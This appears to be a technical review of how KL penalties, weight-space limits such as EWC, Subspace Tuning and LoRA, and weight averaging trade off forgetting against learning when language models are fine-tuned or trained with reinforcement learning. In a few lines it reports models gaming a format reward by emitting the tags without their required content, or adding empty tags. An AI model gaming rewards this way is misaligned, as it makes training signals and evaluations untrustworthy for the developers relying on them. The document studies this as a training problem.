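| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 40.3 | 62.6 → 42.6 |
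| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 48.8 → 42.3 | 58.7 → 52.2 | not reported |
| GRPO, no penalty | 55.9 → 44.3 | 59.3 → 48.5 | 66.1 → 56.6 |
| GSPO | 64.7 → 49.9 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 69.4 → 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 → 53.8 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 69.2 → 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning clearly causes forgetting on this benchmark, though less than SFT does, so MRCL is a better test of the penalty than most of the earlier experiments.

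Luo and colleagues write that GRPO's penalty fails to reduce forgetting and only makes the model learn less. Their results for the 4-billion-parameter model don't support that. With the penalty, it learned almost as much (58.7% against 59.3%) and ended almost 4 points higher, so the penalty seems to have reduced forgetting. The 2-billion-parameter model also lost less with the penalty (6.5 points against 11.6), but it had learned 7 points less and ended 2 points lower, so there the penalty mostly limited learning. They report no run with the penalty for the largest model.

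The differences in final accuracy come mostly from one task, route-finding:

| Route-finding accuracy | Right after training on it | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, penalty | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, no penalty | 46.1% | 15.3% |
| 2 billion parameters, penalty | 25.9% | 4.4% |
| 2 billion parameters, no penalty | 54.8% | 17.1% |

On the other four tasks taken together, the penalized run ended less than 1 point ahead at both sizes. The results don't include the spread across random seeds, so the opposite outcomes on route-finding could be partly luck. Luo and colleagues describe the penalty's effect as inconsistent, which is a fair summary.

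They also attribute to *RL's Razor* the view that GRPO's KL penalty partly explains why models forget less with reinforcement learning, although that paper's main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

### What a small divergence on old prompts guarantees

The theoretical part of the argument is an inequality. Let η_old be a policy's average reward on an old task, π̃ the policy saved at the end of that task, and π the current policy. Then

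$$\big|\eta_{\mathrm{old}}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D̄ is the average forward KL per token. To measure D̄, the old policy writes responses to old prompts, and both policies score each token.

The proof starts from the fact that the average reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence over whole responses. That divergence is the sum of the per-token divergences, or H times D̄.

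The bound is very loose for responses of realistic length. With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of up to 500 tokens and an average divergence of only 0.001 nats per token, it allows a loss of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{500}{2}\times 0.001}=0.5$$

so accuracy could fall from 90% to 40% without violating it. At 2,048 tokens, the limit in these experiments, the same divergence gives a bound above 1, which rules out nothing. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.05 at 500 tokens, the average divergence would have to be 0.00001 nats or less.

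The inequality is more useful for deciding where to put the penalty. Because it holds for any task, a small divergence on old prompts limits how much the model can lose on the old task, and a small divergence on the training prompts limits how much it can gain on the new one. A penalty on the training prompts may still protect old tasks, but only indirectly, through the weights or through similarity between the prompts.

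### Continual policy optimization

Because developers may no longer have the old prompts, the proposed remedy, continual policy optimization (CPO), replaces the divergence on those prompts with a penalty on moving the weights that mattered most for old tasks. This penalty approximates the divergence using Fisher information. To save computation, CPO treats the weights that moved most during earlier training as the ones that mattered most.

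After each task, the code adds the 2.5% of weights that changed most in each weight matrix (10% for the smallest model) to a protected set. During later tasks, the loss includes the average absolute change in the protected weights since the last task ended. The rest of the method is GSPO, so GSPO is the right comparison.

CPO ended 4 points above GSPO on the smallest model, about 11 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 12 on the largest. The two methods' average accuracy right after learning each task differed by less than 1 point, so slower learning can't explain the result. This is strong evidence of protection because it meets the standard of equal learning and less forgetting.

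On the 4-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 67.3% when the weights that had moved most were protected, 56.2% when randomly chosen weights were protected, and 55.9% with GSPO. Penalizing the square of each change instead of its absolute size gave only 57.4%. This result fits poorly with the theory, because the approximation behind CPO leads to a squared penalty. Luo and colleagues explain that a squared penalty permits small changes in many protected weights, which can add up.

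CPO also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eleven benchmarks outside the training sequence from 59.5% to 64.3%, while GSPO lowered it to 50.9%. But on one of them, RealWorldQA, which tests understanding of everyday scenes, the model's score fell from 68.2% to 49.4% after CPO, compared with 59.9% after GSPO.

These results show that drift on old tasks is worth preventing, but they only indirectly support the claim about prompts. Luo and colleagues measured the divergence on old prompts and found it much lower with CPO than with GSPO. They don't report this divergence for GRPO with and without the ordinary penalty. That comparison would have shown directly whether a penalty on current prompts reduces drift on old ones.

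### When the new inputs resemble the old ones

Older research on image classifiers tests this more directly. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) aimed to teach a network a new task without access to the old training images. Before training, Li and Hoiem recorded the original network's old-task predictions for every new image, such as the probabilities it assigned to ImageNet categories for a photograph of a bird. They then trained the network to give the correct new labels while still making the recorded predictions. Apart from a constant and some smoothing of the probabilities, the loss for matching the recorded predictions is a forward KL penalty measured on the new task's inputs.

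The protection should therefore depend on how closely the new images resemble the old ones. The table shows how many points of old-task accuracy the network lost, averaged over three runs. VOC contains everyday objects much like ImageNet's, CUB contains only birds, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Places365 contains scenes.

| Old task → new task | No penalty | Penalty on new images | Old images included in training |
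|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → VOC | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet → CUB | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Places365 → CUB | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The penalty prevented more than half of the loss when measured on natural photographs, but just over a quarter when measured on handwritten digits. Including old images prevented nearly all of it. The penalty changed accuracy on the new task by at most about 1 point, so it was protecting the old task. The last column doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs, because that training also used the old images' correct labels.

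Li and Hoiem's network had separate output layers for the old and new tasks, so it could preserve its old-task outputs for a bird photograph while learning the new label. A language model has only one output distribution for each prompt, so a penalty measured on the training prompts directly opposes learning the intended answers.

Distillation experiments show something similar in language models. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and training minimizes its reverse KL from a teacher, much like a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small student on math problems that took 11 to 14 steps. The student acquired 93–96% of the teacher's improvement over their shared starting model on problems of that length, but only 76–86%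 on problems that took 15 to 17 steps.

They then used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach an 8-billion-parameter one. On two easier math benchmarks, the student reached 99% of the teacher's average score. On three sets of competition problems, it finished 3 points below its starting score, although the teacher was generally better than the student on them. Wang and colleagues had classed those three benchmarks as outside the training distribution because models trained with reinforcement learning lost accuracy on them, so the comparison focuses on abilities already known to be fragile. Even so, close agreement with a stronger model on the training prompts didn't prevent losses on harder ones.

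### Penalties on general text

A more direct solution is to measure the penalty on text that represents what the model should retain. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a forward KL penalty on either pretraining data or text that the frozen reference model can generate before training starts.

If the reference model wrote the text, the penalty is closely related to ordinary training on that text:

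$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here x is a whole passage of text. The first term doesn't depend on the weights being trained, and the second, including its minus sign, is the usual next-token loss. Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training was therefore roughly a forward KL penalty on that text, to the extent that GPT-3 had learned to match its training data.

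In practice, the KL version works better because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, which gives a less noisy signal than a single sampled token. It also works better when the original pretraining data isn't available. Marek and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They didn't have Llama's pretraining data, so they tried another model's, OLMo 3's. Next-token training on this substitute caused more forgetting than using no extra text, probably because the model was learning a new distribution. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting, as did one on text that Llama generated.

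To get that text, they gave the chat model only the special token that marks the start of a document, and it produced passages resembling pretraining data, such as the opening of a research abstract or a piece of Python code. They measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, so the results don't show whether the model kept its conversational manner or its refusals. Text without a user's request may do little to preserve either.

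In their smaller experiments, Marek and colleagues trained models with and without the penalty to the same loss on the new data. The penalty still removed most of the forgetting, so it did more than slow down training.

*Towards Continual Learning* found no reliable benefit from a penalty on the training responses, but it used strengths of only 0.001 to 0.1, while Marek and colleagues often used 10. The two studies also differed in the direction of the KL, the models and the tasks. A better comparison would apply the same penalty to both kinds of text at several strengths.

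Using general text can add only a modest amount of computation. By default, Marek and colleagues used a batch of general text a quarter the size of the batch for the new task, though a developer also has to run the reference model on it. Developers can recover some of this computation by training at a higher learning rate. Low rates also reduce forgetting, but they require many more steps. With general text in the mix, the models could learn quickly at a high rate without forgetting much.

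Two other methods add general prompts to later stages of training. Wang and colleagues added prompts on which the student learned from its original version. Compared with plain distillation, this raised scores on five of eight benchmarks outside the training distribution but slightly lowered performance on the trained task. Phan and colleagues' RECAP mixes general tasks into RLVR and gives more weight to those on which the model is still improving or performing erratically. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 7% on a perception task when trained on reasoning alone, but gained 2% with RECAP. However, RECAP needs general tasks with answers or rewards, while a KL penalty needs only text and the reference model.

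Even a well-chosen penalty can't prevent forgetting if the model has no capacity left for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained two versions of a 6-million-parameter model mainly on English, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. The version trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and was close to its capacity. Changing the penalty strength only changed how much its English worsened for each improvement in Spanish. Larger models forgot less at the same pretraining loss. Lack of capacity could become a practical limit, because developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run.

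## Do limits on the weights protect different things from limits on the outputs?

Limits on the weights and limits on the outputs protect different things, although for small changes one can approximate the other. A penalty on the outputs covers only the prompts that developers measure it on. A limit on the weights also restricts changes in the outputs on other prompts, but it can block useful learning unless it reflects which weights the old abilities depend on.

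### From weights to outputs

Let θ₀ be the reference model's weights and Δ the change that training makes to them. For a given prompt and response, let g be the gradient of the response's log-probability at θ₀, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\log\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta}(y\mid x)\approx\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)+g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

The forward KL is the old log-probability minus the new one, averaged over the reference model's responses. In that average the term with g disappears, because the probabilities must still add up to one. For the same reason, the average of H equals minus the average of ggᵀ. This leaves

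$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\big[g\,g^\top\big]$$

F is the Fisher information on the prompts in D, so it depends on which prompts are used. Reverse KL has the same approximation, so the order of the two distributions matters only once the model has moved some distance from the reference model. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a similar expansion to show that a KL penalty toward the base model acts like a prior on the weights.

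Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns the approximation into a penalty. Before the new training starts, the code estimates F on data from the old task. It no longer needs that data afterwards. The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store for a language model, so in practice EWC often keeps only the diagonal, as *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. The loss is then

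$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

where λ sets the strength. A simpler penalty, L2-SP, replaces every Fᵢ with 1, so it penalizes the plain squared distance from the starting weights. *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes both penalties from ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero.

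Suppose a model has two weights, with Fisher values of 100 and 0.01. Changing the first by 0.1 shifts the outputs by ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5 nats. The same change to the second shifts them by 0.00005 nats. EWC therefore penalizes the first change 10,000 times as much, while L2-SP penalizes the two equally.

Suppose that the new task needs the two changes to add up to 0.1, and that any split works equally well. The L2-SP penalty is smallest when each weight changes by 0.05, which causes 0.125 nats of drift on the old prompts. The EWC penalty is smallest when almost the whole change is in the second weight, which causes 0.00005 nats of drift. If λ were 100 times larger, L2-SP would penalize changes to the first weight as strongly as EWC does, but it would penalize changes to the second weight 10,000 times as strongly.

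### What the approximation misses

The formula is only reliable for small changes, and it can fail badly where the model is very confident. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 99.9% of the time and a single weight sets the log-odds of that answer. The Fisher value is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, because a small change in the weight barely affects such a confident answer. Lowering the log-odds by 6.9 would reduce the probability of "yes" to 50%. The formula gives a divergence of 0.024 nats for this change, but the forward KL is 0.69 nats and the reverse KL is 2.8. EWC can therefore put very little penalty on a large weight change that would undo a firmly established behavior.

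Keeping only the diagonal of F adds another error. If two weights with Fisher values of 100 affect the output in exactly the same way, changing both by 0.1 gives a penalty of 2 nats with the full matrix but only 1 with the diagonal. If their effects cancel, the full matrix gives zero and the diagonal still gives 1.

EWC also depends on the data developers use to estimate F. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) estimates it from 100 batches of text similar to the pretraining data. An ability that never appears in such a sample gets no deliberate protection, so developers using EWC still partly face the problem of choosing prompts. With CPO, they don't need to collect old data, because it protects the weights that moved most in earlier training.

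L2-SP needs no data, but keeping the weights close to their pretrained values doesn't guarantee similar behavior. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a pull toward the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the loss of the model's internal representations. Fine-tuning still suppressed the corresponding behavior, because suppressing it required only a small change in the weights. Ordinary weight decay made the representations disappear sooner.

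### Does it help to know which weights matter?

The clearest comparison of a Fisher-weighted penalty with a plain one is in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025). Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school math using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. They measured forgetting on three common-sense and science benchmarks, and tuned each penalty twice, once to favor retention and once to favor learning. The table shows averages over three runs.

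| Penalty on the LoRA weights | Old benchmarks | Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Fisher-weighted, favoring retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Plain squared distance, favoring retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Fisher-weighted, favoring learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Plain squared distance, favoring learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |

At the gentler settings, the two penalties did about equally well, and both reduced forgetting without lowering math accuracy. At the stronger settings, the plain penalty lowered math accuracy by 6.4 points and the Fisher-weighted one by 0.8. This fits the two-weight example, where a strong plain penalty also restricts weights that could change harmlessly. However, the plain penalty's math score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

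The test favored the Fisher penalty because Sliwa and colleagues estimated F from the same three datasets on which they measured forgetting. The penalty still reduced forgetting on all three when they estimated F from either of two of those datasets alone. Estimating F from one batch per dataset worked nearly as well as using two, and an estimate that included interactions between weights did no better than the diagonal one.

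*Fishers for Free?* (2025) also found that, in tests of EWC on sequences of tasks, a weighted penalty worked significantly better than one that treated all weights alike. But Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, found almost no difference between penalties. They used LoRA to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find useful instructions for AI agents, with one of four penalties: EWC, a plain squared distance, a penalty on changed embeddings, or a KL penalty on the model's rankings. With the full training mix, all four versions found between 60.7% and 60.8% of the right instructions on 2,414 synthetic tasks. They also tied on two sets of real tasks, but these had only 21 and 10 tasks, too few to reveal a modest difference.

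In one direct comparison, limiting changes in the outputs preserved accuracy better than limiting changes in the weights. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught a model new facts and found that its accuracy on a held-out set peaked at about 93%. With the weight limits (LoRA, weight decay and a squared-distance penalty), accuracy finished between 78% and 84%, at most about 5 points better than with ordinary SFT. Self-distillation, which limits changes in the outputs, finished about 13 points better than ordinary SFT.

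The squared-distance penalty had a gradient about as large as self-distillation's, so the gap is unlikely to be due to setting the penalty too weak. The paper's explanation is that limits of this kind restrict all updates uniformly, while the facts at risk are those whose internal representations overlap with those of the new facts. This is an argument against uniform limits on the weights, but it doesn't rule out limits that target the weights or directions an old ability uses.

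### Subspace Tuning

Subspace Tuning, the method proposed in *Towards Continual Learning*, limits the directions in which weights can move and sets no limit on how far. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term measures how much of the layer's input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. The terms with the largest σᵢ are the principal directions, and the method assumes that old abilities depend mainly on them. Let the columns of U_k and V_k be the top k output and input directions. Subspace Tuning then replaces each update ΔW with

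$$\Pi(\Delta W)=(I-U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I-V_kV_k^\top)$$

The left factor removes any change to the protected output directions, and the right factor removes any change in how the layer responds to protected input directions. If W is a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 10 and 0.1, protecting the first input and output directions leaves only the bottom-right entry free to change.

Most of the experiments protect 99% of the directions. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, that leaves a 41-by-41 block free to change, or about 0.01% of the matrix's degrees of freedom. Matrices that aren't square keep more freedom.

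The projection has to come after the optimizer computes its step. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can turn a projected gradient back toward the protected directions. In a small test, researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight short completions, such as the capital of France. They measured how much its loss rose on four unrelated sentences, and the results show this effect.

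| Where the projection applies | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient only | 69% | 0.72 |
| Gradient and accumulated change | 0% | 3.28 |
| Optimizer's step (Subspace Tuning) | 0% | 0.13 |

The two middle rows don't fit well with the idea that forgetting depends only on the update's direction. The version whose update stayed entirely outside the protected directions did more than four times as much damage as the one with 69% of its change inside them. The paper attributes this to badly scaled steps, so the size of the update matters as well as its direction.

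In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from written reasoning in science, finance, pathology and medicine, one domain at a time. Five benchmarks measured its earlier abilities in science, general knowledge, math, coding and instruction following. Some runs used self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own rewrites of the training data. Others recomputed the protected directions every 10 steps, which allows learning in new directions but protects the original model less strictly. The table shows averages across the four domains.

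| Method | Target accuracy | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| SFT | 75.8% | 37.6% |
| SFT with Subspace Tuning | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| SFT with Subspace Tuning, recomputed | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| Self-distillation | 80.1% | 60.3% |
| Self-distillation with Subspace Tuning, recomputed | 80.2% | 78.9% |

With either kind of training, a version of Subspace Tuning matched the unconstrained run's target accuracy and kept far more of the old abilities, which counts as protection by the standard of equal learning and less forgetting. It also cut the forward KL from the starting model on Wikipedia text by a factor of two to four, although training included no output penalty. In a longer run on science, forgetting fell from 8 points at 1.7 billion parameters to about 1 point at 8 and 14 billion.

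The comparison with SFT probably exaggerates the benefit, because SFT ran for too long. On science, SFT scored 77.6% on the target task and 55.5% on old abilities after two passes over the data, but 76.1% and 47.1% after five. All the methods also used the same learning rate. When the researchers varied it on finance, SFT reached its best target accuracy at the lowest rate tested. They say fully tuned comparisons still need to be done.

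The benefit was also smaller where SFT did less damage. An older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 5.5 points of old ability after SFT on science, and 5.7 after Subspace Tuning. When the training task was tool use, Subspace Tuning cut the loss from 11.3 points to 5.6.

A large singular value shows that a layer amplifies a direction strongly, but not that any particular ability uses it. *Fora* (2026) therefore protects the directions that an ability uses, and reports that this preserves the ability better than protecting directions taken from the weights alone. In its controlled test, the improvement came from the choice of directions, not from projection itself. Choosing directions this way requires data that represents the old ability, a requirement Subspace Tuning was designed to avoid.

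### Was the comparison with a KL penalty fair?

The full results of SFT with a reverse-KL penalty in *Towards Continual Learning* are less tidy than the paper's summary of them:

| Penalty strength | Finance: target | Finance: old abilities | Science: target | Science: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4% | 23.6% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2% | 81.7% | 62.5% |
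| 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3% | 79.7% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% | 64.3% |

The starting model scored 78.0% on old abilities in this evaluation, 3 points lower than in the main experiments, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. On science, the strongest penalty preserved slightly more old ability than the weakest, but target accuracy was 5.8 points lower. Without an unpenalized run on science, we can't tell whether even the weakest penalty helped.

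The range of strengths was too narrow to show what a strong penalty does. At 0.1, a full nat of divergence per token adds only 0.1 to the loss. A very strong penalty would leave the model almost unchanged, with its old abilities intact, so the finance scores should recover at some higher strength, but it is unclear how much the model could still learn at that strength.

Strengthening the penalty to 0.1 made forgetting on finance much worse. Accuracy fell from 41.8% to 14.2% on school math and from 24.4% to zero on coding. A narrow range doesn't explain this. The penalty may have interfered with optimization, or the run may have been unlucky. Repeated runs would help distinguish these explanations.

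Reverse KL may also have been a disadvantage, because it barely penalizes dropping rare behavior. The choice of text was probably a bigger one, because neither forward nor reverse KL can directly measure lost coding ability when computed on finance and science questions. Subspace Tuning restricts the weights whatever the prompt. The experiment is good evidence that a weak penalty on the training responses is a poor substitute for Subspace Tuning. It is much weaker evidence about penalties on general text, which Marek and colleagues found effective.

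### LoRA as an implicit limit

LoRA freezes a layer's weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the shared inner dimension of B and A) is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how complex the change can be, but not how large it is or how much it affects old abilities.

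In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), LoRA's low-rank limit on weight changes reduced forgetting much more for code than for math. After instruction training on code, the model scored 50.9% on tests of old abilities with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. After training on math, it scored 56.7% with rank-256 LoRA and 55.9% with full fine-tuning. The model forgot more at higher ranks. It also learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so part of LoRA's advantage could have come from slower learning.

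*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well. At high learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more. Those LoRA models had developed strong singular directions unlike any in the pretrained weights, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. A low-rank change can therefore still be large and damaging.

LoRA's protection was also unreliable in later work. In one of the settings in *Least but not Last* (2026), forgetting was 6.6 points with LoRA and 5.3 with full fine-tuning, while in another it was 0.4 with LoRA and 2.7 with full fine-tuning. The paper also varied which singular directions the low-rank addition started from. In the first setting, starting from the top directions led to 4.6 points of forgetting. Starting from lower ones led to between 2.1 and 2.8 points and slightly higher accuracy on the new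 task. This supports Subspace Tuning's assumption that the top directions are riskier to change.

LoRA might also make the KL penalty unnecessary in RLHF. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used LoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RLHF, adjusting only 0.2% of its parameters. A group of language-model judges preferred its responses to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5% of the time when it was trained with a common form of the KL penalty, and 48.2% of the time when it was trained with no penalty.

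LoRA did not achieve this by keeping the outputs close to the reference model. Late in training, the true KL divergence was about six times as large without the penalty as with the standard penalty. Win rates began to fall once the divergence became large, so stopping at the right time still mattered.

LoRA may have protected factual accuracy. Sun and colleagues asked the models for short biographies and checked what share of the stated facts was correct:

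| Model | Correct facts |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| Full fine-tuning with KL penalty | 34.5% |
| LoRA with KL penalty | 39.4% |
| LoRA without KL penalty | 38.4% |

The fully fine-tuned model came from another research group. Sun and colleagues explain their result by saying that LoRA itself acts as the limit, but they acknowledge that this explanation needs a comparison with full fine-tuning without a penalty, which they lacked the hardware to run.

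### Averaging the weights after training

Developers can also limit the change after training has finished, by averaging the weights from before and after:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$$

At α = 1 the averaged model is the trained model, and at α = 0 it is the original. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested averaging on a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. RLHF raised the reward but worsened reading comprehension and translation, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. The researchers compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on the distance between weights, and a penalty on changed outputs. All of these methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward somewhat, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

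The Fisher expansion suggests why averaging the original and fine-tuned weights can work well. If we keep a fraction α of a small weight change, the reward gain is roughly proportional to α, while the KL divergence is roughly proportional to α². Going halfway back to the original weights would then keep about half the reward gain but only a quarter of the KL divergence. The increase in loss on an old task is also roughly proportional to α² if the original model was near its best on that task.

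Early in training, a KL penalty on the training prompts can also shrink the update, so it has the same advantage on those prompts. But averaging shrinks every change in the weights, including those that affect only other prompts. This may be why averaging kept more of the old abilities at a similar reward when Lin and colleagues compared it with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in PPO, although larger penalties did reduce forgetting somewhat.

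That comparison had a wider range of settings for averaging than for the penalty. Averaging produces a series of models from one training run, while each penalty strength needs its own run. Penalty strengths below 0.05 weren't useful, because training collapsed before the policy reached its highest reward. The penalty also prevented this collapse, which averaging can't do because it needs a successful training run to start from.

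Mixing pretraining text into RLHF, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, was a stronger competitor to weight averaging. With up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, it beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that even this much text was too small a share of the pretraining data to represent every ability.

A single α for the whole model isn't the best choice. In some cases, averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the old abilities. Lin and colleagues attribute this to features that many tasks share. They then used a different α for each third of the layers. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 8.1% to 9.3% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. Those gains are small, but a method that only undid training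 would have lowered the win rate.

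## When does the penalty block learning that was wanted?

The penalty blocks wanted learning when β times the divergence that the learning requires is about as large as the reward it brings. This should be rare at the penalty strengths common in RLVR, though a strong penalty can limit learning at a few decisive tokens. Most experiments that remove a weak penalty test whether training stays stable, and provide little evidence about whether the penalty was blocking learning.

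### Why many RLVR recipes dropped the penalty

RLVR needs less protection from reward hacking than RLHF does. Shah and colleagues mention two other reasons developers give for dropping the penalty: the policy can explore more freely, and training needs less memory without the reference model.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training system for models that reason at length before answering. Yu and colleagues leave out the penalty because they consider it unnecessary for this kind of training. They argue that RLHF aims to adjust behavior without moving far from the initial model, but a model learning long reasoning moves far from it anyway. Later recipes took up this argument.

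This argument shows that the restriction could block useful learning, but not that removing it is harmless. A policy that moves far from the reference model may also lose old abilities, and the paper tests only competition math. Its experiments also don't isolate the effect of the penalty. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30% with ordinary GRPO and 50% after Yu and colleagues added five changes one at a time, none of which was removing the penalty.

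*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to produce very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty, but practice still varies. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) cite MiniMax-M1 and Magistral as models trained without it, and DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Composer 2 (a 2026 model from the coding company Cursor) as models trained with it. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers found that the best penalty strength differed by domain, and that in math a weak penalty or none could work better.

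### How far a given β lets the policy move

Response length helps explain why math might need a weaker penalty. Since the KL divergence at the optimum is at most the gain in reward divided by β, a reward that runs from 0 to 1 gives these upper limits:

| β | Per response | Per token, 1,000-token response | Per token, 10,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 nats | 0.025 nats | 0.0025 nats |
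| 0.001 | 1,000 nats | 1 nat | 0.1 nats |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 nats | 10 nats | 1 nat |

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when each reward is either 0 or 1, so it at least doubles these limits. A fixed β is still ten times as strict per token when responses are ten times as long. A model writing 10,000 tokens could hardly change its general way of writing at β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, but could change almost everything at β = 0.0001.

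Even 25 nats may be enough if only a few tokens have to change. Raising ten tokens from a probability of 10% each under the reference model to near certainty takes about 23 nats. How much a penalty blocks therefore depends on whether the new skill requires a few large changes or many small ones throughout the response.

### Three experiments that seem to disagree

Three teams compared training with and without a weak penalty and reached different conclusions.

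Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, found that the penalty made almost no difference to accuracy. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on math, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. With a variant of GRPO that also rewards short responses, accuracy was 52.6% with the penalty and 52.8% without. With their own method, which rewards responses that depend closely on the question, it was 54.1% with the penalty and 53.3% without. They attribute the change in the direction of the effect to which part of the reward dominates, but differences this small could be noise.

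The penalty is unlikely to have mattered in these runs. At β = 0.001, a gain of 12 points would offset the penalty on a divergence of up to 120 nats, or about 0.16 nats per token at the average response length of roughly 760 tokens.

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty was necessary. They trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. Training collapsed without a penalty but not with β = 0.0001.

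The evidence for the collapse is a single training curve of the format reward, which the model earns by putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. Liao and colleagues report no benchmark scores for the run without a penalty. Their best small model, whose accuracy rose from 23.3% to 35.4%, answered directly and had no format reward. The tiny penalty also didn't prevent reward hacking. Some responses earned the format reward while leaving out the observations they were meant to contain, and when the researchers added a reward for length, some responses gained extra tags with nothing useful in them.

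Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, also kept a penalty of β = 0.0001 but periodically replaced the reference model, as they had in an earlier project, ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours. In a comparison without the penalty, the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens) fell sharply early in training. Under GRPO, a policy that always writes nearly the same response has little left to learn from.

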